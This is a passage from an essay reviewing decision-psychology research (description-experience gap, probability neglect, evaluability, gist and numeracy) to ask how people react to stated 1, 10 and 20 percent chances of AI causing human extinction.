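People who learn about a risk from experience often respond differently from people who read the odds, a difference psychologists call the description-experience gap. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, give the example of a vaccine that causes a high fever in up to 1 child in 1,000. A parent reads that figure, while a doctor may also remember many children who were fine.

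To test the difference, the researchers gave six problems to 100 students in Haifa, each of whom answered three. Half read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons and could click them as often as they liked, with each click showing one outcome drawn at random. These students then chose which button to play for points worth 2 cents each.

One problem offered a choice between losing 3 points for sure and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble attracted 36 percent of the students who read the odds and 72 percent of those who sampled. Across the six problems, the average difference between the groups was 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if readers gave the rare event more influence than samplers did. Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of up to 20 percent as rare, a limit they call somewhat arbitrary, so their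 definition covers all three AI figures.

Much of the gap comes from sampling error. The students clicked a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. After seven draws, the chance of never seeing an event is 93 percent if its probability is 1 percent, 48 percent if it is 10 percent and 21 percent if it is 20 percent. But someone who sees a 1 percent event once in seven draws has seen it 14 percent of the time. Such samples are accurate on average but badly wrong for each person, so experience alone can lead a large group to see no danger and a few people to greatly overestimate it.

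The students' choices reflected the outcomes they had happened to see. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 samplers saw the loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the other 13.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It found a gap of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure, which was smaller than in the 2004 experiment. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, and it was larger for rarer events. When both options were risky, the gap nearly disappeared on one measure and was much smaller on the other. When people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36 percent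 of trials.

Sampling error is the largest cause of the discrepancy but not the only one, because a gap can remain even when people have seen an accurate sample. Fox and Hadar attributed the discrepancy to sampling error in 2006, which began a dispute that Barron and Ursino (2013) describe in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Wulff and colleagues tested the explanation by picking out 3,681 trials in which the frequency a person had seen was within a tenth of the true probability. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately.

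People might also give extra weight to the outcomes they saw last, which usually don't include the rare event. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of each student's sample predicted 75 percent of choices, and the first half predicted 59 percent. Later results are mixed. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues counted, ten found this recency effect, nine found no effect of order, and two found that earlier outcomes mattered more.

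### Harmless days with AI and a stated 10 percent

Nobody has experienced human extinction, so people know its probability only from description. But many people who read that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing it also use AI regularly, and nothing terrible happens. In the 1970s, Slovic and colleagues made a similar point about driving. Only about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, so nearly every trip without a seat belt ended safely and rewarded the driver for not wearing one. By contrast, the public had no firsthand experience of nuclear power's safety and depended on news reports, which concentrated on breakdowns.

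Harmless days with AI are very weak evidence against a risk of extinction. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, three safe years would be 99.7 percent likely given a ten-year risk of 1 percent, 97 percent likely given 10 percent, and 94 percent likely given 20 percent. Living through them therefore barely helps anyone tell which figure is right. If the danger comes only from future systems, those years are even weaker evidence. People may still find them reassuring, as they do safe car trips.

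The threshold account and the experience account make different predictions. If thresholds matter most, raising the stated chance from 1 to 10 percent should mainly reduce the number of people who don't react at all. If experience matters most, frequent users of AI should worry less than people who rarely use it, whatever figure they hear. One visible disaster should also change their minds more than a higher stated chance would. The weighting curve alone doesn't predict that some people won't react at all, or that frequent and infrequent users will differ.

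A 1 percent chance could plausibly fall below some people's thresholds, since bids in the 1993 experiment split at that level. Chances of 10 and 20 percent are much less likely to fall below them, at least among people who accept those figures. Average bids in the experiment departed clearly from the expected loss only at 1 percent, and the everyday dangers that people ignore, according to Slovic's team, are far less likely than 10 percent.

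Other people dismiss the risk because they don't believe the figure. Someone who privately puts the chance at 1 in 30 million, like the median respondent in one version of Karger's survey, can ignore it as easily as the risk of a falling elevator. Deciding whether to trust the figure also takes effort, because it means weighing the arguments of experts who disagree, and many people will reasonably decide they have better things to do.

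Disagreement among experts could also make people less likely to treat a small risk as no risk. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, fewer people refused to pay anything for protection when the probability was ambiguous than when it was exact, and the rest would pay more. If that holds for AI, fewer people would dismiss a 10 percent risk if the estimate were vague or disputed than if it were precise, and those already worried would worry more.

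## Does fear make people ignore the probability?

Some people react to a small risk almost as strongly as they would to a large one. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argued that strong emotion causes this by making people focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. He was writing a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which had led many Americans to stop flying or buy gas masks.

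Probability neglect has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, any probability above zero has the same effect, so a 1 percent chance is as frightening as a 20 percent chance. In the weak form, a higher chance is more frightening, but not by enough. Sunstein defends the weak form. He accepts that large differences in probability often matter, but argues that emotion makes them matter far less than standard theory predicts. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) write more bluntly in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that "when emotions take charge, probabilities get neglected."

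The weak form resembles prospect theory's flattened weighting curve, but prospect theory uses the same curve for every outcome. Sunstein claims that people become less sensitive to differences in probability as the outcome gets more frightening. Testing this therefore requires comparing outcomes that arouse more and less emotion at the same probabilities.

### Why fear might not follow the odds

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues made the psychological case for probability neglect in *Risk as Feelings* (2001), a year before Sunstein's essay. They distinguish the emotions people expect to have later, such as regret after losing a bet, from the fear they feel now while thinking about a risk. Theories of choice had mostly dealt with expected emotions. Fear can conflict with a person's own judgment of the danger. For example, someone can be terrified of flying but know that a crash is very unlikely.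 Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when the two conflict, fear often determines what the person does.

Fear may be insensitive to probability because it comes largely from mental images. Someone who imagines winning the lottery pictures much the same scene whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, but pictures a very different scene if the prize is $10 million rather than $10,000. If feelings depend on the picture, they should respond much more to the size of the outcome than to its probability.

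Experiments with real electric shocks support this. Participants knew how likely they were to get a shock at the end of a countdown, and researchers measured their heart rate and sweating while they waited. People showed more bodily arousal when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of the shock made no difference to their arousal unless it was zero.

People can apparently feel a fear that hardly responds to the probability and still use the probability when deciding what to do. Weber and Hsee asked people how much they would pay for various risky investments and how worried they would be while waiting for the result. The prices depended on the probabilities of gain and loss, but the worry depended on them much less.

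Feelings might also explain part of the weighting curve. An increase from no chance to 1 percent creates a worry, while an increase from 49 to 50 percent adds almost nothing to an existing one. If so, the curve should bend more for outcomes that people have strong feelings about.

### The kiss and the electric shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) tested that prediction in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Psychologists call the feeling that something is good or bad "affect." Rottenstreich and Hsee compared affect-rich outcomes, which arouse strong feelings, with affect-poor ones, such as modest sums of money.

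In one study, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favorite movie star and $50 in cash. When they imagined that they would certainly get their choice, 35 percent preferred the kiss. When they imagined a 1 percent chance of getting it, 70 percent preferred the kiss.

Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory can explain this switch. Suppose someone values the cash at 50 and the kiss at 40. If a 1 percent chance of either has a decision weight of 0.04, the cash counts for 2 and the kiss for 1.6. The cash stays ahead as long as both have the same weight. If the cash's weight is still 0.04, the kiss wins only if its weight is above 0.05. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* therefore proposes a more curved weighting function for affect-rich outcomes.

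However, the kiss study failed to replicate. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, by Klein and colleagues in 2018, which was part of the large international project Many Labs 2. Of 7,218 people, 51 percent preferred the kiss when it was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely. This difference was in the opposite direction to the original and much smaller, with a Cohen's *d* of −0.08 compared with 0.74. The original result depended on very few people. If its two groups were equal in size, 14 out of 20 people chose the kiss when it was unlikely and 7 out of 20 when it was certain.

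Many Labs 2 didn't try to replicate the electric-shock study, which is more relevant to AI because it concerns fear rather than hope. Some participants imagined an experiment in which they might have to pay a $20 penalty, and others imagined one in which they might receive a painful but not dangerous electric shock. Both groups stated how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The table gives the median payments.

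| Outcome | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 times |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 times |

People would pay less than 50 percent more to avoid the shock when it was 99 times as likely. This is close to the strong form of neglect, and very different from how they responded to a possible loss of $20. When the chance was 99 percent, they would pay more to avoid the loss than to avoid the shock, but when it was 1 percent, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the loss.

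The countdown experiments give the shock results some independent support. But the participants only imagined the shock, and the effect in the kiss study, from the same article, disappeared in a much larger sample. The $7 and $10 figures are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein ran his own experiment on much smaller risks. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1 million or 1 in 100,000. Some students read only that the disease was cancer, while others also read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Each student saw one of the four versions, chosen at random.

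| Cancer risk | Plain description: mean (median) | Emotional description: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |

The tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173 percent with the plain description and by only 81 percent with the emotional one. Sunstein expected this pattern, but the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant. In dollars, the increases were similar, at $123 with the plain description and $108 with the emotional one.

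The medians seem to support the strong form of the claim, since the median for the emotional description was $100 at both levels of risk. Sunstein warns against relying on them, because students had to pick from seven amounts and the only option between $50 and $200 was $100.

The experiment does show that students were insensitive to probability. Across both descriptions, they would pay on average only slightly more than twice as much to remove a risk ten times as large. The list of amounts they chose from may partly explain this. A student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk should pay about $1,000 to remove the larger one, but the highest option was "$800 or more".

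Sunstein also describes experiments by Sandman and colleagues that provide stronger evidence for a role of emotion. They compared nuclear waste, which tends to make people angry, with radon, which doesn't. Even when the risk was identical, people found the nuclear waste much more threatening and were more inclined to act. This outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Outraged people also responded the same way to risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million.

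Still, Sunstein acknowledges that people are poor at distinguishing very low probabilities even when they feel calm. If people react similarly to different risks of this size, that is weak evidence about how they react to the much larger probabilities given for AI catastrophe.

### Is it the fear or the missing number?

Money and electric shocks or kisses arouse different emotions, but they also differ in how easily people can calculate with them. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, point out that a sum of money is already a number. People can turn a 10 percent chance of losing $20 into an average loss of $2, but it is unclear what 10 percent of an electric shock would be. People may therefore respond less to the probability of a nonmonetary outcome, even one that arouses no emotion.

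Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, tried to make side effects and monetary losses comparable. They first asked 40 students in Basel how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect, such as fever or insomnia. The students then chose between pairs of drugs with different side effects and different chances of causing them. They also chose between pairs of gambles in which each side effect was replaced by a loss of the amount they had named.

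Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 francs to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15 percent chance of causing fever, and drug B has a 10 percent chance of causing insomnia. The average loss is 3 francs for A and 2.50 for B, so a student who multiplies each loss by its probability should choose B. A student who follows what researchers call the minimax rule compares only the worst outcomes and should choose A, because fever is less bad than insomnia. This rule serves as a model of strong probability neglect, since it ignores how likely each outcome is.

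When the outcomes were amounts of money, 60 percent of the students chose as if they multiplied the value of each outcome by its probability, and 5 percent chose as if they used minimax, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. When the outcomes were side effects, 30 percent fitted multiplication best and 45 percent fitted minimax best. Students' choice between two drugs was the reverse of their choice between the two matching gambles 46 percent of the time. A study of 80 people found a similar gap with hotel amenities instead of side effects, so pleasant outcomes can also reduce the use of probabilities.

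Another of the experiments hid the probabilities and outcomes behind boxes on a screen and recorded which ones 96 students clicked to see. For each pair of money gambles, they opened outcomes and probabilities about 5.5 times each, on average. For each pair of drugs, they opened outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times. Although minimax was the better description of how 76 percent of the students chose between drugs, the students looked up probabilities almost as often as outcomes, which suggests that they cared about both.

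One explanation is that Pachur and colleagues tested for only two strategies, exact multiplication by the probabilities and complete neglect of them (minimax). Someone who uses probabilities but distorts them heavily could appear to be using minimax. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig therefore compared minimax with prospect theory, which allows for distortion, in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (2015). They gave 82 people 44 choices of each kind, enough to fit a separate curve to each person.

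When the choices involved side effects, minimax best described 31 percent of participants and prospect theory 29 percent, while neither described the remaining 40 percent better than guessing. When the choices involved money, prospect theory best described 95 percent and minimax nobody. So a minority of people do seem to ignore probability when an outcome is unpleasant enough.

Suter and colleagues also tested the missing-number explanation by showing half the participants their own price beside each side effect, as in "fever (15 francs)", but this made no significant difference. Minimax was still the best fit for 22.5 percent of the participants who saw prices, and the curves were about as flat as without them. In one of McGraw and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people who first put a price on an item became as sensitive to probability as they were with money. Those items were consumer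 goods that arouse relatively little feeling, so both explanations may be right, and seeing a price may make people more sensitive to probability only when emotion is weak.

Comparisons within one kind of outcome avoid the problem, and they also suggest that emotion reduces sensitivity to probability. Suter and colleagues divided the money losses by how upsetting people found them. Sensitivity to probability, which would be 1 without distortion, was 0.42 for the less upsetting losses and 0.23 for the more upsetting ones. The more upsetting losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs instead of 15, so their size could explain the difference. An earlier experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe, kept the amount the same. Students were less sensitive to probability when the prize was a $500 coupon for a dream trip to Paris and Rome than when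 it was a $500 discount on their tuition.

### The predictions for 1, 10 and 20 percent

If the strong form is true, people who hear that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction should react as strongly as people who hear 20 percent, and only a stated chance of zero would reassure them. The weak form predicts that people react more strongly as the stated chance rises, and the curves from Suter and colleagues suggest how small the increase could be. With their average parameter values for side effects, the decision weights are 0.54 for 1 percent, 0.73 for 10 percent and 0.78 for 20 percent.

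| | 10 percent compared with 1 percent | 20 percent compared with 1 percent | 20 percent compared with 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction in proportion to the chance | 10 times | 20 times | 2 times |
| Tversky and Kahneman's curve, money losses | 4.3 times | 6.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Suter and colleagues, money losses | 2.4 times | 3.0 times | 1.3 times |
| Suter and colleagues, side effects | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
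| Strong neglect | the same | the same | the same |

The row for side effects is only a rough guide. Much of its flatness comes from the height of the curve, which varied greatly between participants. At a more usual height, a 20 percent chance would have 2.2 times the weight of a 1 percent chance.

A small experiment can easily miss a slope this shallow. Suppose people rate their reaction from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the average is 50 for a stated chance of 10 percent. The side-effect curve then predicts an average of about 53.5 for 20 percent. An experiment would need about 500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, so a smaller one that finds no effect isn't good evidence for the strong form. Comparing 1 percent with 20 percent is a much better test, because the predicted average for 1 percent is about 37, and 25 people in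 each group would usually be enough to detect the difference from 20 percent.

The effect of probability also depends on what a survey measures. In Weber and Hsee's study, probability affected prices more than it affected worry, so raising the probability from 1 to 20 percent may increase worry about AI less than it increases support for a policy with serious drawbacks. Sunstein expects people to give more attention to probability when they can see what they would lose by ignoring it, and a question that mentions higher taxes or slower medical progress would show them that.

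A flat response could also have nothing to do with fear. People who don't believe the figures should react equally weakly to all three, whereas people who neglect probability should react equally strongly. A frightening story might also make extinction seem more likely. That wouldn't be neglect, because people would still be responding to a probability, just a higher one. Researchers can separate these cases by giving participants the stated figure and then asking how likely they think extinction is.

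Treating 10 and 20 percent alike isn't necessarily irrational. Sunstein allows that focusing on the worst case may be sensible when nobody can assign a probability. The AI figures are disputed degrees of belief, so a reader could reasonably decide that the difference between one expert's 10 percent and another's 20 is too uncertain to act on. Treating 1 and 20 percent alike is harder to defend.

### Is extinction frightening enough?

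Extinction may be too abstract to cause the fear that the theory requires. Loewenstein and colleagues give the example of a man who dies in a car accident. Readers react more strongly when they are told that a truck rolled onto his car and crushed his skull than when they are told that he "sustained fatal injuries". In one experiment, people would pay more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorist acts than for insurance that covered death from any cause, even though the second also covers terrorism. "Human extinction" is more like "any cause" than like "terrorist acts", because it doesn't bring a particular scene to mind.

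Fear is probably also weaker when the danger is further in the future, and many AI forecasts cover decades. People who expected a strong electric shock in 12 minutes had a lower average heart rate than those who expected it in 3 or 6. Loewenstein and colleagues say that people readily fear things that threatened their ancestors, such as snakes and heights, but often feel little fear of cars and guns even when they know the danger. AI is newer still, so it may also cause little fear. None of these experiments involved extinction, so applying them to it is partly guesswork, but they all suggest that a percentage alone will frighten people less than the danger warrants.

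If emotion causes people to neglect probability, they should be fairly sensitive to the number when told plainly that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. A vivid account of how everyone would die should make their reactions stronger but less sensitive to the number. If McGraw and colleagues are right, reactions should be fairly insensitive to the number even when the description is dull, because extinction has no price that people could multiply by 10 percent. An experiment like the arsenic study, with 1 and 20 percent in place of the two cancer risks, could show which explanation is closer to the truth.

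## Can people tell a 1 percent chance from a 10 percent chance?

Even without feeling fear, people might react similarly to stated chances of 1, 10 and 20 percent because they can't tell whether a figure is large. Nearly everyone knows that 10 is more than 1, but someone who hears only "10 percent" has no second figure to compare it with.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, demonstrated the problem by asking 116 students to imagine shopping for a secondhand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary tended to offer more. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary.

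Psychologists distinguish separate evaluation, in which people judge one option alone, from joint evaluation, in which they judge options side by side. Evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad without comparing it to another. According to Hsee, features that are hard to evaluate have less influence in separate evaluation, and easy ones have more.

With AI, people can easily see that extinction would be terrible, but the probability is harder to evaluate. Someone who hears a single figure is therefore likely to react mainly to the word "extinction". This looks like probability neglect, which is caused by fear and calls for calming people down. But if people react this way because the probability is hard to evaluate, they need something to compare it with.

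### What makes a number meaningful

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports an experiment that varied how much people knew about a scale. In it, 294 students rated a fictional university applicant's potential from 0 to 10. The applicant had scored 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400 on an unfamiliar exam, and each student saw only one score. All the students knew that higher scores were better. Some also learned the average score, and others learned the lowest and highest possible scores.

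| What students knew about the exam | Score of 1,100 | Score of 1,200 | Score of 1,300 | Score of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

The best and worst scores produced ratings only 0.7 points apart when students knew nothing else, but 5.3 points apart when they knew the range. Students who knew only the average mostly distinguished scores above it from scores below it.

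Hsee and colleagues point out that people can understand a number and still find it hard to evaluate. A traveler knows what $50 is worth but may not know whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country.

A probability is easier to evaluate than a score on an unknown exam, because most people know that it runs from 0 to 100 percent. However, all three AI figures are in the bottom fifth of that range, so knowing what chance of extinction counts as normal would help more. To a listener who takes zero as normal, 1, 10 and 20 percent are all worse than normal and should seem similar, as scores of 1,300 and 1,400 did to students who knew the average. If the listener has heard that the median AI researcher says 5 percent, 1 percent may sound reassuring, while 10 and 20 percent both sound bad.

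### The chemical plant

Kunreuther and colleagues explained their chemical plant results by evaluability. According to Sunstein, each participant considered only one risk, and the average amount people would pay for insurance did not differ among chances of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. It was also basically the same for 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. The highest of these chances, 1 in 650, is only about 0.15 percent, so the experiments don't show that people would confuse 1 percent with 10 percent.

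People needed more than one extra number to become sensitive to differences in probability. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need "fairly rich context information", particularly scenarios with known probabilities that evoke their own feelings of risk. Comparing a risk with another that people have no feeling for would presumably just give them a second puzzling number.

Russian roulette is one suitable scenario for the AI figures. One round, with one bullet in six chambers, has a 17 percent chance of death, which is between the middle and high AI figures. Most people have a strong feeling about that game and would know at once that 20 percent is a lot.

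*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, which is based on surveys and experiments with 5,520 people in the UK, recommends giving readers context by showing them a range of imaginary people, described by age and health, who face very different risks from the disease. Participants found this more helpful than the probabilities of other dangers. The risk of human extinction doesn't vary from person to person, so the closest equivalents are other people's estimates of that risk, or estimates for other causes of extinction, such as asteroids.

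People who see two risks side by side may not respond in proportion either. Sunstein describes a survey by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues in which more than 40 percent of respondents would pay the same to reduce risks of death that differed greatly in probability. In a later study, people would pay only 20 percent more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. Sunstein suggests that people can see which of two small risks is worse but still think of both as "small".

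### Exact figures and gist

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory, which explains why a word like "small" might matter more than the figure. According to the theory, people who read a number separately store its exact wording, called the verbatim trace, and its gist, meaning what the number amounts to. The verbatim trace fades quickly, while the gist lasts longer. When deciding, people rely on the simplest gist that lets them choose.

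The simplest gist distinguishes only "some" from "none". If that doesn't settle the matter, people move on to "more" and "less", and they use exact figures only if they have to.

Reyna and Brainerd applied this to a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a program that will save 200 for sure to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the same programs are described by how many people will die, most people prefer the gamble. In gist form, the first choice is between saving some people and perhaps saving none, which favors the sure option. The second is between some people dying and perhaps nobody dying, which favors the gamble. Reyna and Brainerd then left out the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved or nobody dies. Without a "none" to contrast with "some", people's choices no longer differed between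 the two versions.

The simplest gist of all three AI figures is that there is some chance of extinction. A person who hears only one figure may need nothing more precise to decide whether to worry. Someone who hears both 1 and 20 percent can't tell them apart using "some" and "none", so they have to use "more" and "less". The theory therefore also predicts that people notice the difference when they compare figures, but it adds a prediction about memory. A week after reading an article, people who saw 10 percent and people who saw 20 percent may both remember only that experts think AI could kill everyone.

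Reyna and Brainerd argue that people rely on gist more as they gain experience and that a good gist captures what matters for the decision, so they don't consider this reliance a defect. The danger is that people may treat a 1 percent chance as "basically none" rather than "some". Anyone who does will react very differently to 1 percent and 10 percent, but mostly because the two fall into different categories, not because one is ten times the other.

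### Words attached to numbers

Survey designers sometimes give respondents the gist of a probability by labeling it in words. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a survey in which Randle and Eckersley asked 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries how likely humans were to be wiped out within 100 years. The lowest option, 1 in 100, was labeled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labeled "Slight possibility".

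These labels match a scale that the economist Thomas Juster published in the 1960s to measure whether people expected to buy things such as cars. On Juster's scale, a 1 in 10 chance is a "very slight possibility" and a 1 in 5 chance is a "slight" one. The words make sense for sales, because a dealer shouldn't count on a customer who has a 1 in 5 chance of buying, but they make much less sense for deaths. The COVID-19 researchers called a 1 in 5 chance of dying a very high risk.

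The labels also make answers hard to interpret. In Randle and Eckersley's survey, someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1 percent had to choose the same option as someone who thought it was zero.

People may miss that distinction even without labels. In 2018, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* surveyed 395 Americans, who typed their answers as percentages. When asked for the chance of extinction within 100 years, 20 percent typed 0, 12 percent typed 1, and only 4 percent typed a number in between. One reader of the results suggested that people type "1%" because it feels like the bottom of the scale, even if they would agree with an expert who said one in a million. Some listeners might likewise think that an expert who gives AI a 1 percent chance of causing extinction is politely saying it won't.

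### How many people can use the figure?

The 2019 Lloyd's Register Foundation World Risk Poll tested numeracy with one question, which asked whether 10 percent is bigger than, smaller than or the same as 1 out of 10. *Low numeracy is associated with poor financial well-being around the world* (Bruine de Bruin and Slovic, 2021) analyzed the answers of 153,165 people in 141 countries.

| Answer | Low-income countries | High-income countries | All countries |
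|---|---|---|---|
| The same (correct) | 24 percent | 68 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 percent is bigger | 15 percent | 7 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 percent is smaller | 11 percent | 6 percent | 9 percent |
| No answer | 50 percent | 19 percent | 42 percent |

Even in high-income countries, about a third of people didn't give the correct answer. So if one newspaper writes that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and another writes "1 in 10", some readers won't realize that the two agree. But most of those who failed gave no answer, and interviewers had invited people to say if they didn't know, so the results may understate what people could work out with more time.

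The question also doesn't test whether people can rank 1, 10 and 20 percent, which is easier because the bigger number is the bigger chance. Ratios that start with 1 are trickier because a bigger second number means a smaller chance, so 1 in 100 is the smallest of the three AI figures and 1 in 5 is the largest. A standard numeracy test described in *Numeracy and risk literacy* checks this skill by asking people to pick the largest of three disease risks, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

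*Numeracy and decision making* (2006), by the psychologist Ellen Peters and colleagues, describes four experiments on how numeracy affects judgments. Highly numerate people were less swayed by how a number was presented. In one experiment, according to *The Psychologist*, 33 percent of the less numerate students and 5 percent of the more numerate preferred a jar with 9 winning beans in 100 to a jar with 1 in 10, a mistake known as ratio bias.

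In another of the experiments, which Peters describes in *Numeracy and risk perception*, participants read about a patient who might leave a psychiatric hospital. They learned either that "10%" of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, or that "10" of every 100 would. Less numerate people gave an average risk rating of 2.5 for the percentage and 3.9 for the count, while the more numerate gave 3.7 and 3.8. There were only about 46 participants, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but "10 percent" on its own apparently seemed less dangerous to less numerate people than to the more numerate.

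In the World Risk Poll, by contrast, people were as likely to say that 10 percent is bigger than 1 in 10 as to say that it is smaller. Bruine de Bruin and Slovic note that the poll's question involved only the numbers, not violent patients. People asked about patients may have found the count more frightening because they pictured one of the ten attacking someone.

An experiment by Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters is the most relevant to the AI figures because it used probabilities of 1, 5 and 10 percent. Its 58 participants, mostly graduate students, read simulated intelligence forecasts of a terrorist attack that could cause 1,000 deaths and injuries. According to Peters, the stated probability had little effect on how likely the less numerate participants thought the attack was. They responded more to the story in the report. The more numerate participants did respond to the probability. The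 sample was small, but people this educated should have found the numbers easier than most newspaper readers would, and some still made little use of a tenfold difference.

More numerate people also infer more from a single figure. On a podcast summarized by Social Science Space, Peters gave the example of a life-saving treatment that has a 10 percent chance of killing the patient. Highly numerate people realize that the patient has a 90 percent chance of surviving the treatment, while less numerate people may think only about the 10 percent. Similarly, a numerate listener who hears that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction can infer a 90 percent chance that it won't. The second figure adds some context that the speaker didn't give, though it could either calm the listener or make them more alarmed that the chance of survival is no higher.

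### Hearing one figure or two

Someone who hears only "10 percent" has to decide whether that is a lot. The difference between zero and 10 percent should be obvious to nearly everyone. The difference between 1 and 10 percent should matter to people who are good with numbers and to those who treat 1 percent as almost nothing. The difference between 10 and 20 percent is the easiest to miss, because both figures mean "a real chance" and people would probably react to them in much the same way.

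Someone who hears "some say 1, some say 20" will see immediately that the second group is more worried. By analogy with the exam experiment, hearing both figures should also make 1 percent seem less alarming, and 20 percent more alarming, than each would alone. In that experiment, knowing the range lowered the rating of the worst score from 5.1 to 3.0 and raised the rating of the best from 5.8 to 8.3. But few people will react to 20 percent as if it were twenty times as bad as 1 percent, judging by what respondents would pay to reduce the risk of injury.

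The listener with two figures also has a problem that none of these experiments posed. In the experiments, each number belonged to a different plant, patient or exam score. The two AI figures describe the same risk, so at least one of them must be wrong. The listener may accept the figure from the more trusted expert, settle on something in between, or remember only that the experts disagree. In the last case, the listener understands that the figures differ but has no probability to act on.

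Most people are somewhere between these two situations. Hsee and colleagues treat separate and joint evaluation as the ends of a continuum, because someone who judges options one at a time can remember the earlier ones. A reader who saw 20 percent last week may compare today's 10 percent with it, if they remember the number and not just the gist. Surveys that ask the same person about 1, 10 and 20 percent in a row make that comparison much easier, so they probably exaggerate how much the exact figure matters to someone who reads one headline.

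## Does the period over which a risk is stated change the reaction?

Estimates of AI risk are harder to compare when they cover different periods. An expert's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade implies a higher average yearly risk than an estimate of 20 percent over 30 years, although the second number is twice as large.

### How a yearly risk adds up

Suppose a house has a 1 percent chance of flooding each year. The chance that it stays dry for one year is 0.99. If one year's weather doesn't affect the next, the chance that it stays dry for two years is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, so the chance of at least one flood is 1.99 percent. For a yearly chance *p*, the chance of at least one flood in *n* years is

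1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An event with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has a 26 percent chance of happening at least once in 30 years and a 63 percent chance in a century. Multiplying 1 percent by the number of years would give 30 and 100 percent, so this shortcut is only accurate for short periods.

The same formula converts a total chance into a yearly one. If the total over ten years is 10 percent, the chance of escaping for all ten years is 0.9. The chance of escaping in a single year is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05 percent.

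| Stated chance | Constant yearly chance | Total after 10 years | Total after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent over 10 years | 1.05 percent | 10 percent | 65 percent |
| 20 percent over 30 years | 0.74 percent | 7 percent | 52 percent |
| 1 percent over a century | 0.01 percent (about 1 in 10,000) | 0.1 percent | 1 percent |

The stated chance in the first row is ten times the one in the last row, but the yearly chance is about a hundred times as high. Real forecasts differ in the same way. The AI specialists in Karger's tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, which is about 0.04 percent a year over 75 years. A forecast of "10 percent within a decade" sounds about three times as bad but implies a yearly chance about 25 times as high.

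A constant rate is only an illustration for AI, because the danger may be close to zero until someone builds a system capable of causing extinction, then rise sharply, and fall again if researchers learn to control such systems. The risks in different years may not be independent either. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI will kill everyone within ten years, and a 90 percent chance that it will never do so. That person puts the risk at 10 percent over a decade and also 10 percent over a century, rather than the 65 percent in the table.

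### One trip or 40,000

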